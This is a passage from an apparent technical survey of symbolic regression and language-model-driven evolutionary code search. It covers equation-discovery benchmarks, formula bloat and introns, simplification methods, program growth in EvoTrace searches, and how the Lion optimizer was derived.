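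The true equation may not have the best score when the data are noisy, because noise keeps its R² below 1 and a longer equation can score higher by fitting that noise. Aldeia and colleagues saw this with Hubble's law, which is a straight line through scattered points. On almost every dataset they tested, the programs found either a longer equation that was more accurate than the accepted one or a shorter one that was less accurate.

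### Language models that already know the answer

The Feynman equations may appear many times in a language model's training data. If a problem mentions two masses and a distance, the model can produce Newton's law of gravitation without using the measurements. This is useful to someone who wants the right formula, but it isn't evidence that the model could find an unknown one.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to separate discovery from memory. When its creators gave language models Feynman problems, the error dropped sharply instead of falling gradually, which suggests that the models were recalling the answer. They therefore built 239 problems whose answers are harder to recall. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. In 111 of the problems, a known law appears in an unfamiliar arrangement,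 with one of its inputs as the new output. Kepler's law, for example, would become a formula for distance in terms of period:

D = (P/k)^(2/3)

The other 128 problems, in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, combine familiar scientific terms with invented but plausible ones. In the original tests, the best system identified the correct form 31.5% of the time.

Rearranging an equation does not fully hide it. A model that has memorised Kepler's law needs only one line of algebra to get the version above. *A-SR* (2026), which tests a newer language-model system on this benchmark, acknowledges that the transformed equations can keep recognisable pieces and that the written descriptions also give hints.

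*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 hidden formulas, and entrants receive only tables of numbers. For each request, the website shuffles the problems, rows and input columns and returns only overall scores, so nobody can work out the answers by trying repeatedly.

| Program | Formulas recovered | Overlap with the true formula |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 |
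| DSR | 0% | 0.28 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 |
| Straight line | 0% | 0.25 |

The overlap is the number of subexpressions that the true and fitted formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. A plain linear fit overlaps more with the true formula than Operon's equations do, because Operon adds many subexpressions that the true formula lacks. Kahlmeyer and colleagues used every program's default settings, which may explain some of the zeros. DSR had recovered almost half of the laws in EmpiricalBench.

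The main obstacle for PySR was the length of the true formula. It recovered nearly all of the public Feynman equations with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. The amount of data mattered less. On a selection of 40 Feynman equations, PySR's recovery rate was 96.5% with five samples per input and 100% with 80.

The published ERBench results include no language models. *SURFACEBENCH* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tests them on equations for 183 curved surfaces. The same surface can be written as several kinds of equation. A sphere, for instance, is x² + y² + z² = R², but one can also solve for z or describe each point with two angles. Across all the surfaces, systems based on language models recovered the exact equation 4% of the time, and other programs did so 6% of the time.

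Kabra and colleagues used a looser measure, in which a language model judged whether each answer had the right form, ignoring the values of constants. For surfaces with z given directly in terms of x and y, OpenEvolve with GPT-4o-mini had the right form half the time, and PySR a quarter of the time. But OpenEvolve's average error corresponds to an R² of 0.02, hardly better than predicting the mean, while PySR's corresponds to 0.82. OpenEvolve often produced the right kind of formula but failed to find the constants. PySR more often fitted the surface well with the wrong formula. That mistake is more misleading, because readers can at least see from a poor fit that something is wrong.

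Equations that fit the data well also often failed outside its range. Kabra and colleagues fitted equations to points between −5 and 5 on each axis and tested them between 5 and 10 in both directions. Many that were accurate inside the original range were much less accurate outside it, especially where the true surface grew quickly or oscillated.

The language models in this study were GPT-4o-mini and two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. A stronger model would probably fit constants better, particularly if it could run its own numerical optimiser. But it would also have memorised more published equations, which makes secret tests such as ERBench more important.

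## Do equations grow as the search runs, and what keeps them short?

Equations in an evolutionary search tend to get longer unless something stops them, and much of the extra length has no effect on their predictions. Size limits and simplification counteract this growth, usually with only a small loss of accuracy where researchers have measured it.

### How branches that do nothing build up

Kepler's law, k × D^1.5, has five nodes. Two changes can more than double its length without altering its value:

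| Formula | Nodes | Value for k = 2, D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| k × D^1.5 | 5 | 16 |
| k × D^1.5 + (D − D) | 9 | 16 |
| k × D^1.5 + (D − D) × D | 11 | 16 |

In the last formula, the factor (D − D) is always zero, so whatever it multiplies has no effect. A later crossover can replace the final D with a branch of any size without changing any prediction.

Researchers call such inactive branches introns, after the stretches of a gene that do not code for protein. Early studies cited in *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) reported that introns make up most of an evolved program.

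Such branches also remain in published results. In *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*, Roy, Dey and colleagues (2025) print formulas that nine programs found for the same data on catalysts. One formula from BSR, the Bayesian program that did badly in the 2021 benchmark, contains Q + μ − μ. Another contains 0 × (χ − χ)/t, which equals zero.

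### Why evolution favours longer formulas

One explanation is that introns protect the useful part of a formula. Crossover cuts a tree at a random node, and any cut in the five-node version of Kepler's law falls in a part that affects its predictions. If the final D in the table grows into a branch of 21 nodes, the whole formula has 31, and about two cuts in three fall inside the inactive branch. The long formula's children are therefore more likely than the short one's to predict as well as their parent. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this idea to Andrew Singleton.

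An experiment in *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) supports the idea that unused code protects programs from harmful changes. The programs were lists of instructions, and some ended in long stretches that never ran. When each program could mutate only once, longer programs did better than shorter ones with identical working code, because the mutation often hit the unused part. When every instruction had its own chance of mutating, extra length gave no protection, so the advantage disappeared. The test was clean, but it involved mutations in lists rather than crossover between trees.

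Another explanation is that more long formulas than short ones give any particular set of predictions. At each of the five nodes in Kepler's law, one can add 0 on either side, subtract 0, multiply by 1 on either side, divide by 1 or raise to the power 1. That gives 35 seven-node formulas with the same value, and each of those has even more variants with nine nodes. A search that moves at random among equally good formulas tends to drift towards longer ones because there are more of them.

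*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) lists the crossover-bias theory among five well-known explanations of why formulas grow. The theory starts from the fact that crossover alone doesn't change the average size. Suppose two parents have 11 nodes each, and one trades a nine-node branch for a single leaf from the other. Their children have 3 and 19 nodes, so the average is still 11. But the three-node child is probably too simple to fit the data and soon loses its tournaments, so the surviving formulas are longer on average than their parents.

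*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) recounts Walter Tackett's finding that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection, and did not bloat when the search ignored performance altogether. All three explanations are consistent with this finding, so it does not help to choose between them. They may all be right, since the three effects can operate in the same search.

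### How long published equations get

The 12 formulas that Aldeia and colleagues printed in the 2025 edition of SRBench have between 3 and 29 nodes, but they were the ones closest in size and accuracy to accepted scientific formulas. Equations for ordinary data are often longer. DIGEST's equations averaged 53 nodes under its size cap, and TPSR's averaged 96 without that cap.

The programs can be compared directly on the catalyst data, which covers 18 oxide perovskites, a family of minerals that can speed up the release of oxygen when electricity splits water. The task is to use a given current and seven properties of the material to predict the voltage needed to sustain that current. Roy and colleagues split the 1,080 measurements at random into training and test data five times. The table gives the range of formula sizes and the average test error for six of the programs.

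| Program | Nodes | Average error (millivolts) |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 7 | 70 |
| gplearn | 10–15 | 79 |
| HierBOSSS | 26–40 | 63 |
| BMS | About 29–50 | 66 |
| BSR | 58–76 | 82 |
| Operon | 89–104 | 64 |

PySR's equations could have at most 20 nodes, and gplearn added a small penalty for each node. Operon's formulas are long partly because almost every variable has its own fitted coefficient, which adds two nodes each time.

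BMS, the Bayesian machine scientist, produced this formula of 47 nodes, not counting the absolute-value signs:

V = −a·μ·√√| R·χ_B·√|a| / μ + [(ρ + a) / ((χ_B − a·χ_A)·R)] × [ρ / (N·(χ_B + μ))] / [(χ_B + a)·R + 2t] + ρ |

V is the voltage and ρ is the current per square centimetre. The material contains two kinds of metal atom, A and B. R is the size of the A atoms, N describes the electrons of the B atoms, and χ_A and χ_B measure how strongly each kind attracts electrons. μ and t are ratios of atomic sizes, and a is a fitted constant.

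On the same split of the data, PySR returned a formula with seven nodes:

V = 0.016 × ρ + 4.00 × μ

The short formula's error was 75 millivolts, against 68 for the long one. A reader can see from the short formula that each extra milliamp per square centimetre requires another 0.016 volts. In the long one, μ appears once as a multiplier and twice in a denominator, so a reader has to calculate whether a larger μ raises or lowers the voltage. The constant a appears five times in the long formula. It is added to a current in one place and to a measure of attraction for electrons in another, so it can't represent a single physical quantity.

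### Do the extra nodes improve accuracy?

HierBOSSS, which Roy and colleagues designed, combines two ways of keeping formulas short. It builds each formula as a weighted sum of small trees, eight in this case, and makes deep trees improbable from the start. The probability that a node at depth m has branches of its own is

p = 0.95 / (1 + m)²

This gives 95% at the top of the tree, 24% one level down and 11% at the next. After the search, a statistical criterion removes terms that add too little accuracy. In the catalyst study, five or seven of the eight terms remained, and the pruned formulas predicted almost exactly as well as the unpruned ones.

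HierBOSSS's error was a tenth lower than PySR's, but its formulas were about five times as long. Operon's formulas were almost three times as long as HierBOSSS's and no more accurate. This suggests that, on this data, going from 7 to about 30 nodes was worthwhile but going much further was not.

The data limits what a longer formula can achieve. The 18 materials and five levels of current give only 90 combinations of inputs, each measured 12 times, and no formula can predict the differences between measurements with identical inputs. Almost every test row also has the same inputs as rows in the training data, so the test would hardly penalise a long formula that had memorised the 18 materials. That makes it more impressive that HierBOSSS kept up with Operon, but these errors don't measure how well the formulas would predict a nineteenth material.

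Consistency across splits matters to a reader as well as length. PySR found the same formula on all five splits, with slightly different constants, while HierBOSSS found a different formula each time. All five HierBOSSS formulas use the current, N and χ_B, but they differ in which other properties they include.

When the data comes from a compact law, a shorter formula can be more accurate than a longer one. Roy and colleagues ran tests on five Feynman equations. On the most complicated one, without noise, HierBOSSS had a typical error of 0.014, compared with 0.172 for PySR and 0.229 for Operon. The comparison was uneven, because HierBOSSS ran for about 19 minutes and PySR for just over one.

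### What each kind of limit costs

A cap on size matters only if the search reaches it. PySR's catalyst formulas had 7 nodes under a cap of 20, so its rule for choosing from the Pareto front must have kept them short. DIGEST's equations averaged 53, close to the cap of 60, so the cap probably affected many of them, but Jin and colleagues did not report a run without it. Roy and colleagues varied a related limit, the number of trees in HierBOSSS's sum. Raising it from 6 to 12 improved results on the catalyst data only marginally and took longer.

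A limit on depth can reduce performance much more. SISSO++ builds every formula up to a chosen depth and then picks the best. In the Feynman tests, it always recovered the laws within that depth, but two of the five laws were deeper, and a search that reached them would have had to list far too many formulas.

A gentler approach is to make size a second objective alongside accuracy. The search then keeps short formulas without discarding long ones, so the most accurate candidate can survive whatever its length. In de França's program TIR, switching to this approach did not reduce accuracy on small datasets. But the user still has to choose a formula from the Pareto front, and may choose a long one.

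BMS scores formulas by description length, the measure that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend. On the catalyst data its formulas were about half as long as Operon's, and its average error was only 2 millivolts higher. Formulas scored this way can still be hard to understand, as the 47-node formula shows.

Limiting nesting is a more direct attempt to keep equations legible. DIGEST forbids a sine or cosine inside another, and the logarithm of an exponential or the reverse. Banning log(exp(x)) rules out no equations, because it equals x. The effect of banning nested sines and cosines on performance is unknown. None of the 34 known equations that Jin and colleagues used to measure recovery has one trigonometric function inside another, so their tests could not have revealed a loss.

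A check on physical units would reject the 47-node formula because it uses a in conflicting roles. Units can also shorten the search. AI Feynman used them to halve the length of the momentum formula. A correct law passes the check if the table contains every relevant quantity with the right units. Many useful approximations pass only if their fitted constants can have units too. PySR's short formula, for instance, needs one constant in volts and another in volts per unit of current. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues measured how such a check affects accuracy.

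### Simplifying with algebra

Another approach is to let formulas grow and shorten them afterwards. SymPy, a free Python library for computer algebra, is an obvious tool for this, but it rewrites formulas into standard forms, which are not always the shortest. For example, it automatically turns 3 × (x + y), which has five nodes, into 3x + 3y, which has seven and uses the constant twice. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) cites earlier research in which SymPy sometimes increased the number of fitted constants. For this reason, Aldeia and colleagues counted the nodes in the 2025 benchmark with only trivial simplifications, such as merging constants.

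The order of the steps also matters. Take the formula

(x + 1)² − x² − 2x

which has 13 nodes and always equals 1. To discover this by algebra, one expands the square, which lengthens the formula to 17 nodes, and then everything except the 1 cancels. A program that accepts only steps that shorten the formula will never expand the square.

Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping every version. It stores the formula in an equality graph, which groups together expressions that are known to be equal, and then works as follows:

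1. Find every place where an algebraic rule applies.
2. Add the rewritten versions to the graph without deleting the old ones.
3. Merge any groups that turn out to be equal.
4. Repeat until the rules produce nothing new, then extract the cheapest version, for example the one with the fewest nodes.

Olivetti de França and Kronberger (2023), in *Reducing Overparameterization of Symbolic Regression Models with Equality Saturation*, used equality saturation to remove redundant constants from evolved formulas. It reduced the number of constants to the minimum with high probability, and much more consistently than SymPy.

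Redundant constants make a formula harder to fit as well as harder to read. In p₁x + p₂x, only the sum of p₁ and p₂ matters. If the right sum is 3, 1 and 2 fit as well as 100 and −97, so no single pair of values is best. In *Effects of reducing redundant parameters in parameter optimization for symbolic regression*, Kronberger and Olivetti de França (2025) identify this as a problem for the numerical methods that many leading programs use to fit constants.

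The graph used in equality saturation can grow exponentially, so Olivetti de França and Kronberger (2025), in *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs*, ran only one round of rewriting each time new formulas arrived in their evolutionary program, eggp. The graph stores every formula the search has visited, so crossover and mutation can avoid producing one that is equivalent to an old one. This can prevent much repeated work, since an earlier study found that only about 40% of the formulas visited by a simple evolutionary search were distinct. For small expressions, the change made a basic program competitive with PySR and Operon without extra computation. *EGG-SR* applies the same idea to searches that use reinforcement learning or language models.

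### Simplifying by comparing predictions

Equality saturation needs a list of algebraic rules. Guilherme Aldeia's doctoral thesis, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, describes a method that works without one. It treats two branches as equivalent if they give nearly the same values on the training data:

1. Calculate the value of each branch on every training row.
2. Convert this list of values into a string of 256 bits, using a method that tends to give similar lists the same string.
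3. Look up the string in a table of branches seen earlier. If a stored branch has nearly the same values and fewer nodes, use it instead.
4. Otherwise, add the new branch to the table.

In one run, the program learned to replace x·x with x² and log(exp(x)) with x. Most of the duplicates in the tests were long ways of writing a constant or a single input, as one would expect if bloat is mostly branches that do nothing.

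Some of the replacements hold only on the training data. For example, the program shortened max(x₅², x₀) to x₅² because x₅² was always larger in that data. If x₀ were larger in new data, the simplified formula would give a different answer from the original. A reader couldn't tell from the simplified formula that a condition had been dropped.

Aldeia tested simplifying every new formula during the search, with 30 runs on each of six datasets. The final formulas did not change significantly in size, but the median reduction in test error was about 18% or 20%, depending on whether simplification started from the bottom or the top of the formula's tree. Aldeia suggests that removing useless branches made room under the size limit, which the search filled with useful ones.

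Researchers have long disagreed about whether introns help evolution. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* reports an earlier study in which pruning them in every generation significantly worsened the search. The protection theory would explain this result. The Aldeia and eggp results suggest that modern programs can do without much of this redundancy. They don't prove that all of it is useless, because Aldeia's search could create new inactive branches after each simplification, and eggp never tries to remove every intron.

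### Why node count is a poor measure

The formulas in Aldeia's tests did become simpler by another measure, one that gives each operator a weight and counts nested operators more heavily. (The reported median reduction is over 100%, which is impossible for a positive quantity, so only the direction of the change is reliable.) Two formulas from the catalyst study show why such a measure might be useful. HierBOSSS produced this one, with 30 nodes:

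V = 2.103√μ + 0.282χ_A + 0.254ρ/χ_B² + 0.005Nρ − 0.214μρ

BMS produced this one on another split, with 29 nodes:

V = √√| √|Q/a| / (B − χ_B) | + √μ

where B = a × √(ρ + χ_B√ρ) / (χ_B × (a + R))

Q is the electric charge of the A atoms, and the other symbols are the same as before.

A reader can see how the voltage depends on the current in the HierBOSSS formula by collecting the three terms that contain ρ. Each extra unit of current adds 0.254/χ_B² + 0.005N − 0.214μ volts. For a material with χ_B = 1.8, N = 5 and μ = 0.42, that is 0.0784 + 0.0250 − 0.0899, about 0.0135 volts, which is close to the 0.016 in PySR's formula. A reader can also study one term at a time, because the terms are added together.

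The BMS formula cannot be split into parts like this. The innermost ρ goes through eleven operations, four of them square roots, before it affects the voltage. The effect of the current depends on every other variable in the formula except μ, and working out that effect requires calculus or a computer.

Aldeia's measure does separate the two. It multiplies each operator's weight by the total complexity of its inputs, so the weight of an operator near the top of the tree multiplies everything below it. If addition and variables each have a weight of 2 and logarithms have a weight of 9, log(x) + y scores 2 × (9 × 2 + 2) = 40, while log(x + y) scores 9 × 2 × (2 + 2) = 72, although both have four nodes. The same kind of calculation gives the HierBOSSS formula less than 3,000 and the BMS formula about 890,000. The measure ranks the two formulas correctly, but the BMS formula is surely not 300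 times as hard to understand, and different weights would give a different ratio.

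## Do evolved programs grow as the search runs, and what keeps them short?

Programs that language models evolve tend to grow, but only modestly in most of the searches that researchers have measured. Many edits only change constants, and many restore lines that the search had deleted. Most of these searches were short, and longer ones may behave differently. Several methods can keep the code short, but researchers have measured the effect on the score for only a few of them.

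### Growth in 121 recorded searches

The most detailed evidence comes from Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* Their EvoTrace collection contains every program, prompt and score from 121 searches. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can rerun a search from any point with something changed.

The four search systems were OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. In GEPA, a language model writes down lessons from earlier attempts. EvoX changes its own search strategy as it runs. Five language models wrote the code. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles. The other ten were C++ problems from AtCoder programming contests, where entrants look for the best solution they can find. Each search ran for 100 iterations.

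On the mathematical tasks, the final best program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the contest tasks, both ratios stayed close to 1. The contest programs started out large, and the searches mostly adjusted the existing code.

At these rates, a program with 100 lines and 20 constants would grow to 133 lines and 34 constants. The extra constants make the code harder to understand than you would expect from its length, because a reader has to work out why each one has its value and what would happen if it changed.

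Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort the edits into nine types. The most common type changed constants. Edits that replaced the algorithm or made it faster were less common but more likely to raise the score.

### Deleted lines that come back

For each edit, Pelleriti and colleagues checked whether the added lines matched lines that an earlier edit had deleted from the program's ancestors. In the median search, about 30% of added lines did. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations, and the share of returning lines rose during 118 of the 121 searches.

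One search evolved a program for the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The program used simulated annealing with a cooling rate of 0.99992. An edit changed the rate to 0.99988, and within five iterations another edit restored the old line. Later edits deleted and restored that line again.

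The 30% figure may overstate exact repetition. The main text describes the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the count includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing.

Language models may return to old code because they favour certain forms. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked models to change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change regardless of its effect. In 87% of these chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, whereas random mutation produced about 143 from the same starting programs. The result varied greatly with the prompt and the model, and one reasoning model reached 225 structures. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, so the pattern may be weaker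 in Python.

Reusing the same few structures might also limit growth. Random mutation drifts towards longer formulas partly because there are more of them, and a model that reuses structures has less opportunity to drift. But Gurkan and colleagues counted structures and did not measure length, so this is only a possibility.

A returning line often replaces another one, so recycling need not make a program longer. But it does make the program's history hard to work out from the final code. Comments can be especially confusing. In one edit from the Heilbronn searches, the new cooling rate has the comment "slightly slower cooling", which compares it with a value the edit deleted, so someone who sees only the final program can't tell what the cooling is slower than.

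Some lines in an evolved program may be there for no particular reason. For each of 36 edits that had set a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times. Nearly all of the new programs ran, but very few matched the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's, so different code could achieve much of the same gain.

### How much of the improvement is tuning

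Since so many edits changed constants, Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether a simple tuning program could do the same work. They took 36 programs from the middle of searches on the mathematical tasks and tuned each one as follows:

1. A language model chose up to eight constants worth adjusting and gave a range for each.
2. EvoReplay moved these constants into a labelled block at the top of the program and left the rest of the code alone.
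3. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which values to try next, tested 24 combinations.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs and left eight unchanged. For the other six, all 24 combinations did worse than the original values. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole search, and 13 matched or beat it. In one Heilbronn search, the best score after 100 iterations was 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of the same search raised that program's score to 0.886.

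These results suggest that the later edits often added little that tuning the constants could not. To understand the method, a person could therefore read a program from the middle of the search, with its constants tuned, instead of the final one. It would probably be shorter, and its main constants would be in one place. But this was a small test on mathematical tasks only, and the contest programs may have gained more from their later edits.

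Some code may also help only on the public test cases used during the search. AtCoder judges contest entries on hidden cases, and Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the final programs on them. In 9 of 30 comparisons, the final program did better than the starting program on the public cases but worse on the hidden ones. In another 9, it did better on both. A reader may find a clear purpose for a line of code that only fits quirks of the public cases.

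### Do other searches show the same growth?

The *CodeEvolve* study measured growth on three mathematical problems, with three runs on each. The median edit made the program 4, 15 or 16 lines longer, depending on the problem. Growth can't have continued at that rate for long, because ten 15-line edits would add 150 lines, and the best programs on the problem with the 15-line median averaged only 167 lines in total. Between 36% and 45% of accepted edits left the program the same length or made it shorter.

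Longer programs scored no better on that problem, circle packing. On the other two problems, length and score had weak positive correlations of 0.17 and 0.33, and the best programs were between a third and a half longer than the median program. So some of the extra code was probably useful.

Most edits in these runs replaced at least 80% of the program, which may have helped limit growth. A model that rewrites a whole program can leave out code that no longer does anything, while a model that makes small edits has to delete it deliberately. The way a model edits also seems to affect how often it reuses deleted lines. On one contest task, Pelleriti and colleagues found that 20% of one model's changed lines differed from a deleted line only in their numerical values. When the same model had to write out complete programs, the share was 2%.

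Growth was clearer with older models. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) studied searches that used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and found that code became steadily longer with repeated prompting. More complex programs tended to score better at bin packing and general numerical optimisation. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, simpler programs did better but the code still grew, which is bloat in the strict sense.

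Guo and colleagues report that a longer search produced shorter code in their lunar lander study, but their figures conflict. They report that increasing the calls to the language model from about 45 to about 200 raised the average reward from 67 to 144 and cut the code from 80 lines to 59, and they suggest that the longer search removed redundant logic. These were separate searches, so no single program shrank from 80 lines to 59, and the 59-line figure comes from only one program. The study's results table also gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter searches, so if the table is right, the code grew with the longer search.

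### Why short searches may not predict long ones

Each search in EvoTrace ran for 100 iterations, but most of the programs it produced did not lead to the final program. The median final program was only six edits from the starting program on the mathematical tasks, and four on the contest tasks. If every edit made a program 5% longer, six edits would make it 1.34 times as long, which is close to the measured figure, and sixty would make it almost 19 times as long. Growth may well level off before then, but a lineage of six edits is too short to show whether it does.

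Many searches are much longer. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which evolves rules for managing a language model's memory, includes a run of 1,500 iterations. The *CodeEvolve* runs each tested roughly 750 to 2,800 programs, and the best programs averaged only 167 to 250 lines, which is weak evidence that programs can stay fairly short in longer searches. FunSearch's far longer runs also returned short functions, but it evolves only a small part of the program and favours shorter code.

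*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed record of a very long search. The search used random mutations instead of a language model. By the end of runs that each covered 300,000 programs, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. Useless statements are a risk in searches that use a language model too, but the share would probably be lower.

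| Search | Amount of searching | Code length |
|---|---|---|
| Pelleriti and colleagues, mathematics | 100 iterations | 1.33 times the starting length |
| Pelleriti and colleagues, contests | 100 iterations | About the starting length |
| *CodeEvolve* | About 750 to 2,800 programs per run | Best programs averaged 167 to 250 lines |
| Guo and colleagues | About 45 or 200 model calls | 80 lines (or 30 to 50) with 45 calls, 59 with 200 |
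| Chen and colleagues, random mutation | 300,000 programs per run | About 70% of statements had no effect |

Starting size also matters. The contest programs hardly grew, but this may not hold for large programs in general, because a contest entry is a single file with one purpose. In a codebase with many files, a search could add a second version of a function that already exists elsewhere, and these experiments could not have revealed that.

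### How 21 statements became the Lion optimizer

Chen and colleagues searched for a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They started from AdamW, a standard optimiser that takes nine statements in their notation. The search produced a program of 21 statements, which they reduced to six and named Lion.

| Version | Statements |
|---|---|
| AdamW, the starting point | 9 |
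| Raw evolved program | 21 |
| After automatic removal of redundant statements | 12 |
| Lion | 6 |

In the first part of the cleaning, a computer went through the program once and recorded which statements had contributed to each variable. Any statement that contributed to none of the outputs could be removed. For example, the raw program calculated the sign of a variable, overwrote the result on the next line, and never used either value.

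Chen and colleagues then simplified the remaining 12 statements by hand:

- Three statements squared a number m, took the square root and divided m by the result. Since m/√(m²) is 1 when m is positive and −1 when it is negative, a single sign function could replace them.
- One statement stored a hyperbolic cosine in a variable that the next training step overwrote before using it. The automatic check had kept this statement because the variable counted as an output.
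- Two statements limited the size of the gradient and took its arcsine. Chen and colleagues removed both after seeing no loss of quality without them.
- Two averaging steps, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, became one running average with a constant of 0.99.

The resulting rule is

c = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

w ← w − r × (sign(c) + λ × w)

m ← 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Here w is a weight, g is its gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, r is the learning rate, and λ controls how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves up or down by the same amount, r.

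Lion only approximates the evolved program. The program's unrounded constants combine to about 0.998, while Lion uses 0.99, so old gradients fade from Lion's running average more than five times as fast. Removing the arcsine also changed the calculation slightly. Algebra alone could not justify these changes, so the shorter rule needed its own tests. Image classifiers trained with Lion were up to 2 percentage points more accurate than those trained with AdamW, but on some large language and image-text datasets the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Google has used Lion in its search advertising system.

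The form of the programs made this cleaning possible. Each was a list of assignments that ran once, from top to bottom, and drew on a set of 45 common mathematical functions. Chen and colleagues had tried adding loops and conditions, but left them out because they did not improve the results. Without loops or conditions, a single pass is enough to find the statements that can't affect the output. This is harder in ordinary Python, where a line may matter only when a certain condition holds, or may change data that another function uses later. The researchers could also test a simplified rule on small training tasks, and they knew enough about optimisers to recognise a running average in two odd-looking lines.

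### Limiting the part that may change

The simplest way to limit growth is to let the search change only a small part of the program. FunSearch does this by evolving one function inside a fixed skeleton. The reader then only has to understand that function, but the search can't find any improvement that requires changing the skeleton.

*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) took a similar approach to problems such as packing hexagons. The search evolves one function that creates a starting arrangement, one that improves an arrangement, and one that disturbs it at random. A fixed loop repeatedly disturbs and improves the best arrangement, keeping the result if it is at least as good.

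They compared this with GigaEvo, the system they had built on, which evolved a complete program under the same settings and time limits. The three functions packed 11 hexagons of side 1 into a larger hexagon with a side of 3.9245, compared with 3.9296 for GigaEvo. The same functions also produced record packings for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons, but GigaEvo's program produced overlapping hexagons for more than 11.

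In this case, limiting the search did not lower the score. But the fixed loop is a strong search method that GigaEvo's program did not have, so the loop may account for much of the score. The comparison also does not show how much either program grew.

### Rewarding short code

A search can also favour short code in its scoring or selection, as FunSearch does and AlphaEvolve can. Comparisons of the same search with and without this preference are hard to find, so how much it reduces performance is mostly unknown.

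The best measurement comes from Kasenberg and colleagues, whose simplified cognitive models kept at least 90% of the gain in prediction with, on average, 30% of the original models' estimated complexity. Most of the original complexity therefore contributed little to the predictions.

Some systems sort programs by length without penalising the long ones. OpenEvolve's archive keeps the best program in each range of lengths, so a person can decide later whether the extra code is worth it. In preliminary tests, Kravatskiy and colleagues tried sorting programs by code complexity and found no benefit, but they were looking for higher scores. The archive could still have been useful to someone who wanted a simpler program. CodeEvolve's developers suggest adding program length to their archive in future.

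Measuring complexity does not always lead to simpler code. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) describes a system that learns which structural features of programs go with high scores and uses them to advise the language model. These features include several measures of complexity, but the aim is a higher score. On a task where longer programs do better, such advice could make the code grow.

### Removing parts and testing again

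After the search, researchers can delete part of a program, rerun the evaluator, and leave the part out if the score holds. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), an earlier project that evolved whole machine-learning algorithms, used this method after an automatic check like the one for Lion. For example, the researchers removed a sine calculation because accuracy did not change significantly without it.

A program can score higher after losing code. In one of the Heilbronn searches, an edit deleted the final phase of the algorithm and the score rose by 0.067. The same edit also changed several constants, so the deletion may not have caused the improvement. EvoReplay can remove parts of a program systematically, but Pelleriti and colleagues report no results from this.

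This method is harder to use on programs that involve chance, as many evolved optimisers do. Suppose a program's score varies by about 1% from run to run, and deleting a block of code lowers the average by 0.1%. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 800 runs of each version. Testing one block at a time can also mislead, because two blocks may do the same job. Deleting either one then changes nothing, but deleting both breaks the program.

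### Asking a language model to rewrite the code

A language model can also rewrite the finished program with clearer names, fewer repeated lines and comments that match the current code. The model may change what the program does by mistake, so the new version has to go through the evaluator again, though the evaluator can only catch mistakes that affect its test cases.

Published measurements of how such a rewrite affects an evolved program's score also seem to be scarce. The nearest evidence comes from a study of ordinary code by Peitek and colleagues, described by Gurkan and colleagues, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote programs to make them more readable. The first few rewrites changed a great deal, and after that the versions became more and more alike. With some prompts, the model switched back and forth between a few versions. One or two rewrites may therefore bring most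 of the benefit, and further requests may only undo earlier changes.

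## Can people understand the equations and programs that come out?

Experts have understood some evolved equations and programs well enough to improve on them, usually when the output was short or had a clear mathematical structure. People have mostly judged thousand-line programs by their results, without reading the code. Few studies test understanding directly. Much of the evidence comes from researchers' accounts of their own work and from scores that use a language model in place of a human reader.

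### Asking people about equations

Node count is a poor guide to how easily people can follow an equation, so some researchers have asked people directly. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues used survey answers to build a formula that estimates how interpretable another formula is, so that a search could optimize for interpretability. This is closer to the real goal than counting nodes, but the score is calculated only from the symbols, so it doesn't account for differences in what readers know.

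*SRBench++* (2025), an extension of SRBench by de França, Virgolin and colleagues, included an expert's ratings of equations for predicting COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. The data covered the disease, vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures from August 2020 to April 2022. M. S. Majumder, an infectious-disease expert and one of the paper's authors, looked at the best equations from each of eight programs and rated the statement "I trust this model" for each equation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

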